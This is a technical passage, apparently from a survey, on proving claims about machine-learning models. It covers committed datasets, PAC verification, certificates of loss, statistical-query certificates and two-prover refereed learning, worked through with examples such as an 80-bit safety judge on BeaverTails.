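A commitment prevents the prover from changing the data later, but it doesn't show that the data were independent draws from the claimed distribution. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's accuracy on an unrepresentative sample is still valid, and the flaw in the sample is harder to notice because the verifier never sees the examples.

Tan and colleagues assume that somebody has authenticated the dataset, and they exclude cases in which the prover can choose or forge it. Bagnall and Stewart likewise say that MLCERT's guarantees don't protect against someone who tampers with the data or interferes with the sampling.

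Digital signatures can solve part of the problem. Some cameras already sign their photographs, so a verifier can confirm that an image is genuine if it hasn't been cropped or resized. But a collection of genuine photographs can still be a biased sample if someone left out the difficult ones.

The verifier therefore needs evidence of how the whole sample was selected. For synthetic data, a public generator and a lottery draw can provide that evidence, but only for the generator's own distribution, which is rarely the one customers care about. For real data, a trusted source could draw the sample and sign it as a whole, and the zero-knowledge proof could include a check of that signature.

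## What a certified error bound leaves unproved

Even if the sample, the commitment and the proof are all in order, a customer who knows that a model's error rate is at most 15% still can't tell whether the company did a good job. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a model with a 15% error could be far better or far worse than the alternatives, depending on what other models of its kind can achieve.

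### What PAC verification requires

PAC verification compares the submitted model with a stated class H, such as all networks with a certain architecture. Let R* be the lowest population risk of any model in H. The verifier should accept a model h only if

R(h) ≤ R* + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the parties agree on. The definition has two conditions, which must hold for every data distribution:

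- If the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a model that satisfies the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a model that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

The verifier and the honest prover must also be efficient in computing time and in the number of examples they use. Some protocols meet only a weaker standard, R(h) ≤ αR* + ε for some α above 1. With α = 2, R* = 15% and ε = 1%, a model with 31% error could pass.

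A protocol is worthwhile only if the verifier needs less data than learning would take, or data that is easier to get. With no assumptions about the distribution, learning a model whose error is within ε of the lowest in H takes about d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of H.

The task is easy if H contains a perfect model, because R* is then zero and the verifier only has to check that R(h) is at most ε. A held-out test can do this with a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. The task is harder when R* is unknown.

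### Half of the proof

To show that R(h) is close to R*, a prover needs an upper limit on R(h) and a lower limit on R*. A generalization bound or a held-out test supplies the upper limit. Neither supplies the lower limit, because one model's error rate doesn't determine how low another's could be. The protocols in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* don't supply it either, since they also deal with one model's score.

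The one exception is that a bound of B also limits how much worse the model can be than the best model in any class. An error rate is never negative, so R* is at least zero and the gap is at most B. The lowest bound from the surrogate method on MNIST was 1.8%, so no model of any kind can beat that network by more than 1.8 percentage points. The same reasoning gives a limit of 17.4 points on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 38.2 points, a very weak guarantee, for the 80-bit safety judge on Egida.

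Noisy labels can raise the lower limit on a judge's error rate above zero. Two BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed on 18% of responses. A judge gives each response only one verdict, so it contradicts one of the crowdworkers whenever they disagree, and its error rate against their labels must be at least 9%. If the 18% disagreement rate holds for the data in question, a judge with a certified bound of 20% is at most 11 points worse than the best possible judge. The verifier can estimate the disagreement rate from pairs of labels without the prover's help. This doesn't work for math problems, where the correct answer is rarely in dispute.

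### A class of 80-bit codes

For a lower limit specific to H, take the class of all 2⁸⁰ safety judges that the fixed decoder can build from an 80-bit code. The compression bound limits how far a model's risk can lie above its empirical risk. Hoeffding's inequality works equally well in the other direction, and covering both directions only doubles the number of events in the union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

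|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ m, where m = √( (80 ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With the 300,567 BeaverTails examples and δ = 0.05, m is 1.0 percentage points. Let R̂* be the lowest empirical risk in the class and R* the lowest population risk. The model with population risk R* has an empirical risk of at least R̂*, and its population risk is at most m lower than its empirical risk, so R* ≥ R̂* − m.

If the prover submits a judge that mislabels 20% of the examples, and no other code does better, then R(h) is at most 21% and R* is at least 19%. The judge is therefore within two points of the best in its class. A tolerance of five points would take only about 47,000 examples.

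The verifier therefore has enough data but lacks a reason to believe that no other code does better. Checking all 2⁸⁰ codes, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, would take 38 million years at a billion per second. A general shortcut is unlikely, because finding the best-fitting model is computationally intractable in the worst case even for linear classifiers.

The company doesn't know R̂* either. Training finds a code with few mistakes but gives no evidence that this code is the best one, so even an honest prover can't complete the proof.

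A proof that a model is near-optimal would also compare it only with others in its class. On Egida, an ordinary LoRA adapter made fewer test mistakes than the 80-bit judge. A proof that the judge was the best of all 80-bit judges would not have shown that a longer code could do better.

The same limitation applies to an AI safety proposal by Goldwasser and colleagues. Before activating an AI system, its developers would prove that its policy is nearly as good as the best in a class, judged by human ratings of its behavior. But if every policy in the class is dangerous, the best one is dangerous too. The upper limit on R(h) therefore matters more than the comparison with R* in deciding whether to activate a system.

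### Proving that every model makes mistakes

For some simple classes, a prover can establish a lower limit on R* without a search. Goldwasser and colleagues call the prover's evidence a "certificate of loss". Their introductory example is a model that answers "no" below a cutoff on a line and "yes" at or above it.

Suppose 10% of the data are "yes" examples to the left of some point a, and another 10% are "no" examples to the right of a point b, where b is no smaller than a. A cutoff to the left of a gets all those "no" examples wrong. Any other cutoff gets all those "yes" examples wrong. Every cutoff therefore has an error of at least 10%. The prover only has to send a and b, and the verifier can estimate the two percentages from fresh examples.

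This kind of certificate is not tight. If the best cutoff's mistakes on each side make up 10% of the data, its error is 20%, but the certificate built from that cutoff proves only that R* is at least 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some certificate always proves a lower bound of at least half of R*, which gives PAC verification with α = 2.

Verifying a single cutoff takes as many examples as learning one. Verification needs fewer examples than learning when the line has d segments, each with its own cutoff, which gives a class with VC dimension d. The prover sends a pair of points for each segment, along with the claimed share of the data in each region. The verifier only has to test whether the whole list of shares fits the data, rather than estimate each share separately. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d for this test and roughly as d for learning.

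The formula also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for learning. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier saves data only if the class has more than about 60 billion cutoffs. The later paper *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a protocol for a similar class, in which the model answers "yes" inside any of k intervals and "no" elsewhere. Its verifier needs about √k/ε² examples, so with 100 intervals it needs a tenth of the data that learning does, at any ε.

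Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer proved in 2023 that a verification protocol that works for every distribution needs at least about √d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the tolerance. The VC dimension of a network with ten million weights can be five million or more. Ignoring constants, the protocol would then need at least 900,000 examples for a tolerance of five percentage points, whereas a held-out test can bound the network's own error to within five points with 600.

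### Letting the prover supply the labels

Other protocols don't need a separate lower limit on R* because the verifier runs a learning algorithm that provably gets close to R*. The prover does the part of the algorithm that the verifier can't.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to functions of n input bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity functions, and some important classes, such as small decision trees, need only a few parities with large weights. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds those parities, but it needs labels for inputs it chooses, and the verifier has only random examples. The verifier therefore asks the prover to label these inputs. It picks them to include some whose labels it already knows. The prover can't tell which those are, so a prover who gives many false labels will probably get one of them wrong. Once the verifier knows which parities matter, it can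 estimate their weights from its own random examples.

In this protocol, the number of examples grows with n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes that dependence. Its verifier can approximate the single most important parity to within a fixed error using a fixed number of random examples, regardless of n. The paper also gives protocols for k-juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of their n input bits, and for AC⁰[2], the class of circuits with a fixed number of layers built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates.

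| Class | Protocol | What the verifier saves |
|---|---|---|
| d cutoffs on a line | Goldwasser and colleagues | About √d examples instead of d, with α = 2 |
| k intervals on a line | Bun and colleagues | About √k examples instead of k |
| Sums of a few parities | Goldwasser and colleagues | Random examples instead of chosen inputs |
| The t most important parities | Gur and colleagues | As above, and the number doesn't depend on n |
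| k-juntas | Gur and colleagues | About 2ᵏ random examples, whatever n is |
| AC⁰[2] circuits | Gur and colleagues | Random examples instead of chosen inputs, but α grows with n |

The protocols for functions of bits assume that all inputs are equally likely. This assumption is reasonable in theory but not for photographs or text, where almost every random input would be noise. None of the classes contains modern neural networks.

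The closest application to a trained model is indirect. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) adapts PAC verification to claims about how training examples influence a model's behavior, using a class of linear formulas that predict the behavior from which examples were used in training. A proof that one formula is nearly the best in that class does not show that the model performs well.

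For some classes, verification takes roughly as many examples as learning. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the correct answer is always "yes", but every model in the class H answers "no" on exactly half of about d² possible inputs. The best model is the one whose "no" half comes up least often. To identify it, the verifier has to learn how often the inputs occur, which takes at least about d examples. No prover can reduce that number if the verifier must end up with a model from H.

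The situation changes if the honest prover may use unlimited computing power. Gur and colleagues show that a constant number of labeled examples is then enough for any class, and they conclude that the problem becomes trivial without an efficiency requirement. A simple protocol illustrates why, provided every input has one correct label:

1. The verifier collects enough unlabeled inputs to compare all models in H, and mixes in a few whose labels it knows.
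2. The prover labels everything, and the verifier checks the labels it knows.
3. The prover finds the model that fits the labels best and gives an interactive proof that the search was correct.

The verifier needs very few labels but about as many inputs as learning would take. It does not have to repeat the prover's search, which still covers 2⁸⁰ codes for the 80-bit judges.

All these protocols are designed by hand. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) try to overcome this limitation in *Neural Interactive Proofs* by training a neural network as the verifier. That might extend the idea to tasks like checking code, but a trained verifier has its own population risk because it can err on new inputs, so a customer would need a bound for the verifier as well as for the model.

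### Publishing the answers that training relied on

Ngo and Kim take a different approach, which doesn't depend on the structure of H. Their certificates cover any algorithm that learns through statistical queries, meaning questions about averages over the data distribution. Gradient descent can work this way, because each step needs only the average gradient of the loss. For an algorithm without internal randomness, the procedure is:

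1. The prover runs the algorithm and publishes the model, along with every query and its answer.
2. The verifier reruns the algorithm using the published answers, and rejects if it asks a query that isn't on the list.
3. The verifier checks all the answers against its own examples, which the prover must not have seen.

The queries are fixed before the verifier draws its examples, so a union bound over them is enough. Checking a million yes-or-no averages to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 88,000 examples. The learner needs more examples because each of its queries can depend on earlier answers from the same data.

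The verifier can use its own data distribution, even if the prover used another. If a company trained on newspaper articles and the customer works with tweets, the certificate passes only if the published answers are also accurate for tweets. The customer can also run a version of the check that protects the privacy of its data and needs few extra examples.

In principle, this could cover a neural network trained by gradient descent. For ten million weights and 100,000 steps, the list would have 10¹² answers. With averages scaled to between 0 and 1 and a precision of 0.01, it would take up about 800 gigabytes. The number of examples would rise only to about 157,000, but the verifier would have to compute a gradient for each of them at every step. That is more than a thousand times the work of ordinary training with 128 examples per step.

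Randomness is another obstacle. Ngo and Kim derive the random starting point from a hash function so that the prover can't choose a convenient one. But their guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of times the algorithm draws fresh randomness, and ordinary training draws it at every step, to pick a batch of examples or switch off random units.

Even without these drawbacks, the certificate proves only what the algorithm is known to achieve. If a theorem guaranteed that gradient descent gets close to R* whenever its answers are accurate enough, a valid certificate would establish PAC verification. No such theorem covers the networks that companies train on photographs and text. For those networks, the certificate would show that the model is a possible result of training on the customer's distribution, but not that its error is close to R*.

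Ngo and Kim also prove that statistical queries can't avoid the problem in general. Their verifier turns k queries into a number of examples proportional to log k, while verification for every distribution takes at least about √d examples. So log k must be at least proportional to √d, which makes k exponential in √d. For d = 5 million, √d is about 2,200, and a verifier that needs anything near 2²²⁰⁰ queries is not practical.

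### Comparing distributions only where the models differ

Bun and colleagues connect PAC verification with identity testing, the task of deciding whether data come from a known reference distribution. The usual version needs far too much data. For example, testing whether 100-bit strings are uniformly random takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ examples, because the test has to detect every kind of difference from uniform. Bun and colleagues require the test to detect only differences that can be detected by a limited class of functions, which they call distinguishers.

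For PAC verification, each model in H supplies one distinguisher, which indicates whether the model gets a labeled example wrong. Their protocol then works as follows:

1. The prover sends a model h and a complete description D′ of the data distribution.
2. The verifier tests whether any model in H has a noticeably different error rate under D′ than on real data, and rejects if so.
3. The verifier calculates from D′ whether h is nearly the best model in H.

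If the test passes, D′ gives approximately the right error rate for every model at once, including the best one. This gives the missing lower bound on R*, and the last step needs no more data.

The savings depend on having a good test for the class. For k separate rectangles in a space of fixed dimension, the number of examples the verifier needs grows with k^(6/7) instead of k. With a million rectangles in the plane, k^(6/7) is about 139,000. But the formula also contains (log k)^2, which is about 190 here, and a large power of 1/ε, so the advantage appears only for much larger classes.

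Every step is difficult for neural networks. Nobody has a complete description of the distribution of photographs. The general-purpose test needs about d/ε² examples, as many as learning requires. Finding the best network under D′ is the same kind of search as finding the best 80-bit code. Bun and colleagues focus on how many examples the verifier needs and note that their general tests are not computationally efficient.

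*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, November 2026) is more encouraging about lower limits. It shows that a prover can convince a verifier who sees only a constant number of examples that a distribution over k values is far from uniform, whereas proving that it is uniform takes at least about √k examples. Proving the difference takes fewer because a single event with the wrong probability is enough to show that two distributions differ. The claim that R* is large is similar, since it means that the data are far from anything a model in H could label perfectly.

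Canonne and colleagues extend their protocol to many other properties, but only if distributions with the property can be learned from few examples. Data distributions that some large network could label perfectly are much too varied for this. An event that exposes one network's mistakes also gives no information about the next network.

### A rival instead of a proof

A customer who can't get a lower bound on R* could invite competitors to submit a better model. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a verifier who must choose the better of two models with help from two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest.

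The verifier draws random inputs and sends them to both provers, who report the models' outputs and the correct answers. If the reports agree, they must be right, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the verifier checks a single disputed value and, for the rest of the comparison, believes the prover who had it right.

Ignoring constants, a verifier without a prover needs 10,000 labeled examples to choose correctly whenever the two error rates differ by more than one percentage point. Canetti and colleagues estimate that with one prover, the method of Goldwasser and colleagues needs 10,000 unlabeled inputs and 100 labeled examples to measure one model's error to within one percentage point. With two provers, the verifier needs the unlabeled inputs and one check. This is much less work when labeling an input requires a laboratory experiment, as it does for predictions of how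 proteins interact.

The method can also compare two models with tiny error rates and guarantee that the chosen model's error is at most, say, 10% higher than the other's. The verifier still makes only one check, but an honest prover may have to run the models on exponentially many inputs.

For the 80-bit judges, a rival who found a better code could submit it, and the verifier could confirm the improvement with little computation. If nobody submits one, that is some evidence of how hard people tried, but it doesn't set a lower limit on R*. The verifier also has to be sure that the provers are rivals, because if they agree on the same false reports, there is no dispute to check.
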